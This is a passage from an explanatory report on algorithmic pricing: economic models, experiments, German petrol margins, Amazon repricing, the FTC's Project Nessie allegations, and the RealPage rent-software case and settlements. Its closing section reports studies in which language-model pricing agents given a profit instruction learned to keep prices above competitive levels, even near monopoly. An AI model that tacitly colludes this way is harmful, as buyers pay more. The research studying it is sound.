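Brown and MacKay also show that sellers free to choose their rules will not all choose the ordinary best reply. In the coffee market, if A's rule is 25 + r/4, B does better with a rule that leads it to charge 35.7. The argument holds only if sellers keep their rules long enough for rivals to learn them and adapt. A seller that keeps rewriting its rule has made no commitment, so its rival has less reason to avoid undercutting it.

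Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers and estimated that differences in pricing technology had raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the model of competition being right.

This mechanism is the clearest case of software that benefits its owners at buyers' expense. With the rule 25 + r/3, the code works and no forecast is wrong. Compared with the Nash price, the two sellers together earn 243 more, and buyers' surplus falls by 538.

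### People choosing pricing rules

Real sellers may not find such rules on their own. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested their pricing dashboard with 966 people and gave different groups different guidance on using it. Each participant built a rule that competed with one other person's rule for 50 periods, and each pair played five such games. Prices ran from 2 to 10, costs were zero, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each period. A coin toss settled ties.

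Some participants saw a warning about price wars, worded like those that repricing companies publish. Some could consult a chatbot. One group could also pick from a menu of ready-made rules, and another could install "tit-for-tat" with one click, a rule that starts at the maximum price of 10 and then copies the rival's last price. If both sellers use it, each earns 5 per period on average. A seller who cuts to 9 earns 4 more in that period, but then shares the sales at 9 and earns 0.5 less in every later period, which cancels the gain after eight periods.

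The researchers also calculated how each rule from the first game would have done against the rules of people who had received no help.

| What participants had | Average price in the experiment | Average price against rules built without help |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Price-war warning | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and menu of rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
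| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 3.86 |

The chatbot alone did not change prices significantly, but every version with the warning raised them. In the one-click group, 40% of the rules were some form of tit-for-tat, compared with 8% among people who had only the dashboard. Prices rose less when the opponent had received no help, so part of the effect came from both sellers seeing the same suggestion. This matters because competitors in real markets often buy their software from the same company. The participants were members of the public rather than professional sellers, who might need less prompting or might distrust it.

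About a third of the rules that people built without help undercut the rival or kept lowering their own price. Those rules were good at winning sales, but winning sales was a poor proxy for profit. The average seller with only the dashboard earned about 1.7 per period, while two sellers at the top price would have earned 5 each. The warning helped sellers who wanted profit correct a misspecified objective, and buyers paid higher prices as a result. Repricing companies have a reason to give this kind of advice because clients who earn more are more likely to keep their subscriptions.

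## Evidence of higher prices in petrol and online retail

Researchers can calculate the Nash price exactly in a simulation because they choose the sellers' costs. In a live market, they rarely know the costs and often do not know which sellers use software, so they usually study how prices or margins change after sellers adopt it. The best-known such study covers petrol stations in Germany.

### German petrol stations

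Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the data with apps and car navigation systems. Regulators were worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to be able to find the cheapest petrol. The data also let pricing software follow every rival's price. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

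In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) estimated how this software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. They had no list of stations that used it, so they looked for the week when each station's pricing changed most abruptly. In a 2021 draft, they used three measures: the number of price changes per day, the size of those changes, and how quickly the station reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

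Stations that buy software may differ from those that do not. For example, if managers buy it when a competitor opens nearby, the competitor may reduce their stations' margins, and a simple comparison would understate the software's effect. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may pay for software or training, and its decision should not depend on conditions at one station.

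In the 2021 draft, the effect depended on local competition. For stations with no competitor in their postcode area, average margins did not change significantly after they adopted automated pricing, and their highest prices fell. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both adopted it, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, compared with areas where neither had. Average prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

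The study's estimates vary between versions. Two of its authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised a later version that replaced the size of price changes with the station's reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. Ershov gave a third estimate in a talk for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, and Bichler and colleagues quote a fourth from the published paper.

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in adopters' margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
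|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | About 30% | About 9% | About 38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Ershov's 2024 talk | Not given | Not given | 30% (two or three stations) |
| Published paper, as quoted by Bichler and colleagues | Not given | Not given | 28% (two stations) |

In all four versions, margins rose substantially where every local station adopted. The size of the increase is less certain, because the estimate changed when the researchers changed how they identified adopters.

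In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the software was learning not to compete. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This would make undercutting less profitable, as in the simulations where programs responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices.

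The Q-learning programs in those simulations would have needed decades of hourly price changes to learn, far longer than a year. However, Clark and Ershov report that petrol pricing software is first trained on historical data, and it may also use faster methods than Q-learning. The delay is therefore consistent with learning, but the simulations do not explain its length.

The study's main weakness is that a station could change its pricing for reasons other than new software. The brand-based method does not fully solve this problem, because a head office that introduced software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time. The data also end in December 2018, so if most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and margins took a year to rise, the data cover only about six months of higher margins.

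### Repricers that raise prices

The first measured effect of repricing software on Amazon was a fall in prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Leon Musolff, uses data from a company that sells such software. Sellers that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Most of these sellers chose simple rules that undercut the cheapest serious rival. Such a rule works well against a seller who rarely changes prices, but two sellers who both use it start a price war.

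Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which undercut rivals for a while and then raise the price sharply. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other to $16, and one raises its price to $20. If the other's rule is to charge one cent less, its price rises to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. Sellers whose prices followed a daily cycle usually reset them around 4 a.m., when few customers were awake to see the high price.

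Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Sellers may choose resetting where competition is unusually strong, which makes it hard to isolate its effect. The repricing company's computer system was sometimes too overloaded to carry out every scheduled reset, which allowed a cleaner comparison. On days when a scheduled reset happened, the seller's price was 7.7% higher than on days when it did not, and the Buy Box price was 1.9% higher.

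If both of Musolff's average market effects applied to the same $20 product, its price would fall to $18.07 after sellers adopted repricing software, then rise 11.4% to $20.13 after one adopted resetting. This is only a rough illustration, since the averages come from different groups of products, but it suggests that the increase may largely reverse an earlier price war, leaving buyers little worse off than before anyone used software.

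Prices could still rise well above their original level. In one example from Musolff's model, two sellers with no costs offer the same item, and the cheaper one sells 20 − p units at a price of p. The resetting seller does best by letting the price fall from 16 to 4 before raising it again, which makes the average price 10, the same as the monopoly price. The cycle requires one seller that resets and one that only undercuts, because two resetters would compete until their prices reached cost. Cycles were relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

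Resetting partly corrects the sellers' misspecified objective at the buyers' expense, much as the price-war warning did in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues.

Coordination between programs can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* examines sellers whose software sets both prices and bids for adverts. In its simulations, the programs learned to bid less for adverts, which reduced sellers' costs, and prices fell below the competitive level when buyers found it hard to compare products. In Amazon data, heavier use of algorithms was likewise associated with lower prices as comparison became harder. That evidence is weaker than Musolff's because it relies on correlated prices to identify which sellers use software.

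### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023. Its complaint describes an Amazon pricing algorithm code-named Project Nessie. According to the passage quoted by GeekWire, the algorithm identified products for which Amazon predicted that other online shops would follow a price increase, then raised Amazon's price and kept it high once the others had followed. The FTC alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit. Entrepreneur reports that the FTC also claims Amazon switched the algorithm off during periods of outside scrutiny and later turned it back on.

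Amazon denies that this was the tool's purpose. Its spokesman, Tim Doyle, told Search Engine Land that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices (*Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*). He said that it ran on some products for a few years but "didn't work as intended", and that Amazon had scrapped it several years earlier. According to the complaint, Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

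Similar code could fit either account. Suppose a product normally sells for $15, but Amazon and a rival have matched each other's discounts down to $10. A tool that raised Amazon's price to $15 and waited for the rival to follow would end the price war. If the same tool raised the price from $15 to $18, it would do what the FTC alleges. The prices before and after each increase, along with the sellers' costs, would help show which account is more accurate.

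The three-question test also gives a different answer for each account. If the FTC is right, Nessie met Amazon's objective at buyers' expense. If Amazon is right, its price-matching rule was the misspecified objective, and Nessie was a failed attempt to fix it.

No court has decided whether Nessie raised prices unlawfully. In 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He did not decide whether the remaining allegations were true. The first trial will decide only whether Amazon is liable, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge issues sealed order in Amazon antitrust case*. Any remedies would come later.

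The court moved the trial from October 2026 to 29 March 2027. In *Price Fixing*, Rhodes (2026) reports that both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November and that replies are due on 23 December. The date may still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a separate California case should postpone the federal trial.

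The case covers much more than Nessie. The FTC and the states allege that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers over $11 billion a year. According to Rhodes, the FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has automatically made a seller's offer ineligible for the Buy Box if it finds a lower price elsewhere.

Such a rule could raise prices outside Amazon. Suppose a seller wants to keep $20 from each sale and pays $5 in fees on Amazon but only $1 on its own website. It would charge $25 on Amazon and $21 on the website. If the seller lost the Buy Box because of the lower price, it might raise the website price to $25. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

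### Poster sellers who agreed on prices

The purpose of the software was much clearer in *United States v. Topkins*. David Topkins was an executive at a company that sold posters and framed art on Amazon's marketplace. Between September 2013 and January 2014, he and other sellers agreed on prices for certain posters. They adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes, and Topkins wrote code that made his company's software set prices according to the agreement. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice announced that he had agreed to plead guilty to price fixing and pay a $20,000 fine.

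In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 for agreeing with its rival GB eye that neither would undercut the other on Amazon's UK site when no third seller was cheaper. The companies used repricing software to carry out the agreement. GB eye avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel.

*The risks of using algorithms in business* (Oxera, 2020) lists explicit agreement first among the routes to algorithmic collusion. Software makes such an agreement easier to keep, because a program that checks prices every few minutes leaves a cheating seller little time to profit.

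The poster sellers misused software that did what they wanted, so its objective was not misspecified. A more precise objective would only have helped the cartel. The legal question was simpler than in the petrol market because the sellers had made an agreement, so prosecutors did not need to show that the software had learned to collude.

### What market data cannot reveal

Assad and colleagues had data only on prices and station characteristics, and they state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies they mention. Margins could be higher because the software learned to keep prices high, because someone designed it to do so, or because it predicted demand better.

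Better prediction alone does not explain the results well, because it should also have helped stations without local rivals. But those stations may serve more regular customers, which would leave the software less to learn. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market, but Assad and colleagues found no such effect when only one of two stations adopted the software.

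It is harder to tell whether the software's behaviour was learned or designed, because a program that had learned to punish price cuts could produce the same prices as one with a written instruction to match them. The one-year delay suggests learning, but stations may also have come to rely on the software more over time, or its developers may have updated it. Price matching also already existed in the market, since Shell had introduced such a policy in Germany in 2015.

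The researchers also could not observe which software each station used. If two rivals bought their software from the same company, that company could combine their data or give both the same pricing rule. This possibility is central to the lawsuits over RealPage's rent software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey which stations use which products.

They also suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets, for example by cutting a rival's price and observing the response. This would show how the software reacts, but not whether a programmer wrote that reaction or the software learned it. To find that out, investigators would need the code, its training history and the instructions its developers received.

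## The RealPage rent software case

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells revenue management software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. By its own estimate it has at least 80% of the American market for such software, so many of its customers compete for the same tenants. Software that served only one landlord would sometimes recommend a lower rent than the building across the street charges. When both landlords use the same software, it is less clear whose goal the recommended rents serve.

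The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had shared private data through RealPage's rent software and used it to align their rents. Most of what the public knows about the software comes from the Justice Department's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

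### From private leases to a recommended rent

The complaint focuses on two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which landlords used for about 3 million flats. These landlords agreed to let RealPage collect data every night on renewals, rental applications, future vacancies, and the rent on each signed lease after discounts. Agreements for other RealPage products gave it similar data on over 16 million flats, and its staff made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy.

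A landlord can look up the rents that a rival advertises. It cannot normally see what the rival's tenants agreed to pay, what they pay on renewal, or how many of the rival's flats will be empty next spring. According to the complaint, AIRM used such information at several points:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained AIRM's models on millions of leases and applications from around the country. It then applied what the models had learned to every client.
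2. For each floor plan, such as the one-bedroom flats in a building, the software chose peer buildings that were usually nearby and had similar rents. It used the peers' signed leases to calculate a market minimum and a market maximum.
3. Every night it compared the number of leases signed with its forecast, and recommended a new rent if the two did not match. If they did match but the peers' rents had risen, it recommended an increase anyway.
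4. It decided the size of the change by estimating how many leases the landlord would sign at each possible rent, again with the help of competitors' data.
5. In the morning a property manager reviewed the recommendation and entered a rent for the floor plan. The software then worked out a price for each flat, move-in date and length of lease.

In the last step, the software raised the rent for leases that would end when many other flats were due to become vacant, but never lowered it for leases that would end when few were. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this step also used the end dates of competitors' leases. A manager who used that setting but overrode every recommendation would therefore still have charged rents that partly depended on competitors' private data.

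The choice of peers also affected the result. One client asked why the software was comparing its building with others more than 100 miles away when suitable ones were available within five miles. RealPage answered that without the distant buildings, the client's building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases.

### The four guardrails

RealPage also added rules, which it called guardrails, that could override the model's calculations. Amazon sellers set their own price floors, but the most important of RealPage's guardrails used a floor that came from competitors' rents. The complaint describes four:

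- The hard floor stopped the software from recommending a rent below the market minimum. The market maximum was only a "soft ceiling", which recommendations could exceed.
- Revenue protection mode switched on when the software predicted that a landlord would not reach its target occupancy. Instead of lowering the rent to attract more tenants, the software lowered the target number of leases and looked for the rent that would earn the most from that smaller number. Clients could not turn this mode off.
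- Sold-out mode applied once a floor plan had reached its target, even if some flats were still empty. The software then recommended the highest rent that any peer charged. An earlier version had recommended 95% of the highest rent that the floor plan itself had recently achieved, but RealPage changed the rule in 2022.
- The governor treated increases and decreases differently. If the day's best rent would bring in more revenue than the previous day's, the software recommended it. If it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average rent instead.

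An example with invented numbers shows how the first two could work together. A landlord has ten empty flats and wants to fill them all. The current rent is $2,000 and the market minimum is $1,900. The software makes the following forecast, which is correct.

| Rent | Flats leased | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 10 | $18,000 |
| $1,900 | 8 | $15,200 |
| $2,000 | 8 | $16,000 |
| $2,100 | 8 | $16,800 |
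| $2,200 | 6 | $13,200 |

A rent of $1,800 would fill the building and earn the most, but it is below the hard floor. No permitted rent would lease ten flats, so revenue protection mode lowers the target to eight. The highest rent at which eight tenants will sign is $2,100. The software therefore recommends raising the rent by $100, even though the landlord asked it to fill the empty flats.

One landlord had many flats to fill during the busy summer season of 2023, yet the software was lowering its rents only slightly. The landlord told RealPage in June that something in the model must be "broken". RealPage replied that nothing had gone wrong and that the model had calculated that the landlord would make more money if it chose to "lease fewer units at higher prices". In another case, a RealPage employee explained internally that AIRM could not find a rent above the market floor that would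 reach the client's target, so it had reduced the target.

The hard floor could have a larger effect when many neighbours used the software. If every landlord in an area used it, had the others as peers and followed every recommendation, none would undercut the lowest rent among them. In practice, some buildings did not use the software, and landlords rejected many of its recommendations.

### How the design encouraged acceptance

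A property manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time. RealPage required a written business reason for each rejection, including a decision to leave the rent unchanged. It told managers that the reason should be based on information unavailable to the model, such as building work, rather than a preference for another price. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reasons, and if the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's supervisor. Some large landlords used their own staff as advisers, but RealPage trained and certified them.

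Auto-accept put recommendations into effect without a daily decision, by default whenever the rent changed by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off. They could also choose partial acceptance, which applied a larger change only up to the limit. With a limit of 4%, a recommendation to raise a rent of $2,000 by 5% would raise it to $2,080. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn auto-accept on with limits of 0%. This had no effect at first, but it meant that the advisers only had to argue for wider limits later.

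Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to match. This affects whether the objective counts as misspecified, because a landlord who judges success by revenue growth has less reason to call an empty flat a failure.

It is hard to tell how much this changed rents. From January 2017 to June 2023, landlords' final rents for new leases were within 1% of the recommendation 40–50% of the time, within 2.5% nearly 60% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The last two figures are weak evidence of influence, although the Justice Department treats them as signs of it. A manager who ignored the software and made a small change to yesterday's rent would often have ended up within 5% of the recommendation, which is $100 a month on a rent of $2,000.

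### RealPage's defence

RealPage describes its product as advice in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a brief against New York's law on rent software. In a 2024 public statement, the company said that landlords set their own rents and were free to reject its recommendations, and that the software recommended decreases as well as increases. An acceptance rate below 50% gives this defence some support.

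The same point helped the defendants in court. American judges treat an ordinary price-fixing agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, without proof that it did harm. For less clear-cut arrangements, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh the effects on competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains why the federal court in Tennessee that heard the renters' class action chose the rule of reason. The landlords had begun using the software at different times, had not fully delegated their pricing to it, and had no way to punish anyone who ignored it. The plaintiffs also had not alleged the kind of direct communication found in an ordinary cartel.

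The Justice Department's later complaint does describe direct communication between landlords. In 2018, for example, a manager at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how Greystar used auto-accept, and the counterpart gave her its daily and weekly limits. If the allegations are right, the landlords' staff did some of the coordinating themselves, so the algorithm was not responsible for all of it.

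### Estimates of the effect on rents

The most detailed study is Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). They collected data by hand on which management companies had adopted pricing software and combined it with building-level rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Software made rents more responsive to the market, so they were lower in downturns and higher in recoveries. According to an earlier summary of the paper, occupancy during recoveries was lower in markets where more landlords used software.

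Better forecasts alone could explain higher rents in a recovery. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose between buildings. They then tested whether the data fitted better if each company maximised its own profit or if all the companies with the same software maximised their joint profit, as a single owner would. The joint-profit assumption fitted better, and it implied that coordination had raised the average margin by $25 a month per flat, or about $1.3 billion a year across the 4.2 million flats affected.

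The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It put the cost of coordination at $70 a month for the average flat priced with the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The Council did not try to measure the software's overall effect, which would include any benefit from better forecasts.

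The Council of Economic Advisers used a simpler method. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its tenants, because they can move to another building. If every building raises its rent by 1%, they lose only 1.93%. The Council assumed that the elasticity changes linearly from the first figure to the second as the share of flats using the software rises.

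A textbook formula shows how this raises rents. A landlord facing a demand elasticity of e maximises profit by charging its cost per flat times e / (e − 1). Suppose that rent would be $1,500 without coordination, when e is 4.79. If a quarter of flats use the software, e falls to about 4.08 and the profit-maximising rent rises to about $1,573. The size of this increase depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. The Council also acknowledged that its elasticities did not change with the level of rents, although economic theory predicts that they should. Because the Council took its main inputs from Calder-Wang and Kim, its estimate does not independently confirm theirs.

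Other economists have questioned what the $25 means. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose work PYMNTS describes, argue that apartment buildings have little to gain from coordinating because they are nearly full. A landlord with few empty flats cannot take in many of a rival's tenants, so it poses little competitive threat. They also point out that a landlord acting alone has reason to leave a flat empty for a while, since it may let for more next month, so vacancies are not proof of coordination.

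*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to separate the effect of information sharing on rents from the effect of collusion. Pooled data can change rents even if no landlord is colluding, because each one makes a better-informed decision. Researchers who compare only independent pricing with joint profit maximisation could mistake one effect for the other.

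The finding on downturns also seems to conflict with the complaint, which alleges that the software resisted rent cuts when demand was weak. Both may be right, since Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, while the clients complained about the guardrails in 2022 and 2023. Or the software may have lowered rents faster than human managers did but stopped sooner. Someone with the software's original recommendations could check this by comparing them with what the model would have recommended without the guardrails.

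### The federal settlement

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle. Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software may no longer use private data from competing buildings when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on private data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from leases still in force. The settlement also changes most of the software features described in the complaint.

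| Feature | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Hard floor | Rents may go below the market minimum by the same percentage as they may exceed the maximum, and the landlord sets that percentage |
| Revenue protection | RealPage may not artificially reduce the target number of leases |
| Sold-out mode | The software may not use competitors' data |
| Governor | Any limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical |
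| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not obstruct it, or reward landlords for accepting |

Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the RealPage judgment. The judgment lasts seven years but can end after four. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months.

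Critics consider the settlement too weak. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, and *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (The Real Deal, 2025) reports that it had already made the changes to its platform. Two days after settling, RealPage sued to block New York's law. Common Dreams quotes an antitrust advocate who took this as further evidence that the settlement was "BS". *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the terms fully resolved its concerns, despite objections from a group that favours stricter enforcement.

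The department's later settlement with Willow Bridge suggests that stricter terms were possible. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, Willow Bridge may not use another company's pricing software if the vendor trained it on other landlords' data. The software also may not use competitors' rents to set a rent floor or limit rent cuts. On a plain reading, these terms could bar Willow Bridge from using even a version of AIRM that fully complied with RealPage's own settlement.

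Even a complete ban on using rivals' data might not bring rents down to the competitive level. Demand models that leave out rivals can also push prices up, as the simulation of Boston rents showed. The settlement's rules on guardrails may therefore matter as much as its rules on data, because without a hard floor, a landlord's software can at least recommend undercutting everyone else.

### Renters' claims and the state cases

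Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords, starting in late 2022. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the Tennessee court approved the class settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. They cover people who rented flats in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, puts the total at $359,925,000. It also states that the settling defendants deny the allegations and that the court has not decided who is right.

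The settlement fund equals less than four months of overcharges by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, and about five weeks by the Council's. Its size cannot show which estimate is more accurate, because a settlement depends on each side's chances of winning as well as on the harm.

Several states are still suing. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders, but that the renters' settlements barred claims on behalf of their residents (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In the North Carolina case, a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's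 case was set for a jury trial on 29 March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

Some landlords have settled with states separately. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million to several states, WSOC-TV reports. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million to nine states (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

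### New York and California

In a law review article, McQuade (2025) argues that existing competition law does not deal adequately with the RealPage scheme, and that new laws should target its critical features without burdening the rest. New York and California have made different choices about which features to target.

New York's governor signed a ban on rent-setting algorithms on 16 October 2025, and it took effect that December. Multifamily Dive calls it the first such ban by a state. The law applies to software that processes information from two or more landlords. It covers programs that recommend rents, renewal terms or "ideal occupancy levels", as quoted in Newsday. RealPage argues that the law violates its right to free speech by restricting lawful advice, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The company has won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the law while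 the case continues. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. These methods remain legal in themselves, but the law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the prices the method recommends. The ban on coercion could apply to a vendor that made its recommendations hard enough to refuse, though a court would have to decide whether requiring written reasons and calling a supervisor amount to coercion.

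### Whose objective the software served

If the complaint is accurate, the software worked as RealPage designed it. RealPage also explained the guardrails to clients who objected and told them that the results were correct. The objective was therefore mostly well specified by RealPage's own standard. Sold-out mode is a possible exception, because RealPage at least considered changing it after it produced volatile rents and large increases.

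For an individual landlord, the answer depends partly on the forecast. The landlord in the invented example earns $16,800 a month at the recommended rent and would have earned $18,000 at $1,800. Because the forecast was correct, a better model would not have helped, and the landlord could reasonably call the objective misspecified. If the software had underestimated demand and ten tenants would have signed at $1,900, a model error would also have cost the landlord money. The landlord who wrote to RealPage in 2023 could have been in either position, or wrong about what would earn the most.

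Landlords as a group might judge the same recommendation differently. Suppose the two extra tenants at $1,800 would otherwise have rented from neighbours for $1,900 each. The rent cut would earn the landlord an extra $1,200 a month and cost the neighbours $3,800. A floor that prevents the cut would therefore benefit landlords as a group, even though it would hurt this one. RealPage's own sales talk had a similar theme, with one executive contrasting the "greater good in everybody succeeding" with competition between landlords that held the industry back.

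This complicates the individual landlord's answer. Like the coffee sellers, landlords who are all free to undercut each other may all earn less, and this landlord could end up with less than $16,800. A landlord who understood this might approve of the floor and accept an occasional bad recommendation in return. Some landlords told RealPage or investors that they preferred competitors who used such software.

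Renters' losses do not make the objective misspecified under the definition used here, because renters had no part in setting it. In the example, eight households pay $300 a month more than they would at $1,800, and two have to look elsewhere. Landlords who dislike a recommendation can override it or cancel the software, but renters can only move, and the next building may use the same software.

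## Language models that set prices

A seller who uses a language model to set prices states the objective in ordinary prose. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instruction "Your task is to generate profits". The quoted passage also covers bankruptcy and order sizes, but not how far ahead the shop should plan or what to do when a customer asks for a discount.

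The model has to fill any gaps in the seller's instruction with its own interpretation, which depends on its training. The seller cannot inspect that interpretation in advance, and rewording the instruction slightly can change it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. These tools have produced little public data, so most evidence comes from simulated markets and a few small shops.

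### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and her co-authors had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each unit costs the seller 1, the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. With 100 potential buyers per period, each seller earns 22.3 if both charge the Nash price and 33.7 if both charge the monopoly price.

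In each of 300 periods, each copy of the model received its unit cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The sellers could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell the model how demand worked or that its rival was a computer program.

Every seller's instruction gave long-run profit as the "TOP PRIORITY" and ended with one of two wordings. The profit wording told the model to explore different strategies without taking "actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording suggested "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither wording mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

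The researchers ran the market 21 times with each wording. Both wordings led to prices above the Nash price, but the profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. If the models set one price an hour, 300 periods would take less than two weeks, whereas the Q-learning programs would need decades.

Sellers given the profit wording consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the undercutting wording did not give the model new information. The undercutting wording seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to the link between lower prices and higher sales. But the two wordings differ in several phrases, so the experiment cannot show which phrase mattered most.

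The model's notes suggest that avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and most of these came from sellers with the profit wording. Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affect prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. It charged substantially more than it had the first time. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038 on average. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation.

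The main result also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the result. Prices ended above the Nash price in 76% of runs with the profit wording and 29% with the undercutting wording. In Garra's baseline runs, prices averaged 1.73 and 1.40, respectively. If both sellers charge 1.40, each earns about 19, which is 15% less than under ordinary competition, so the undercutting wording was a poor way to ask DeepSeek for long-run profit.

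### When the sellers differ

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same model with the same instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, changing one thing at a time and running each combination ten times. They made a seller patient by telling it to value the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's, or short-sighted by telling it to ignore future profit.

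| Sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
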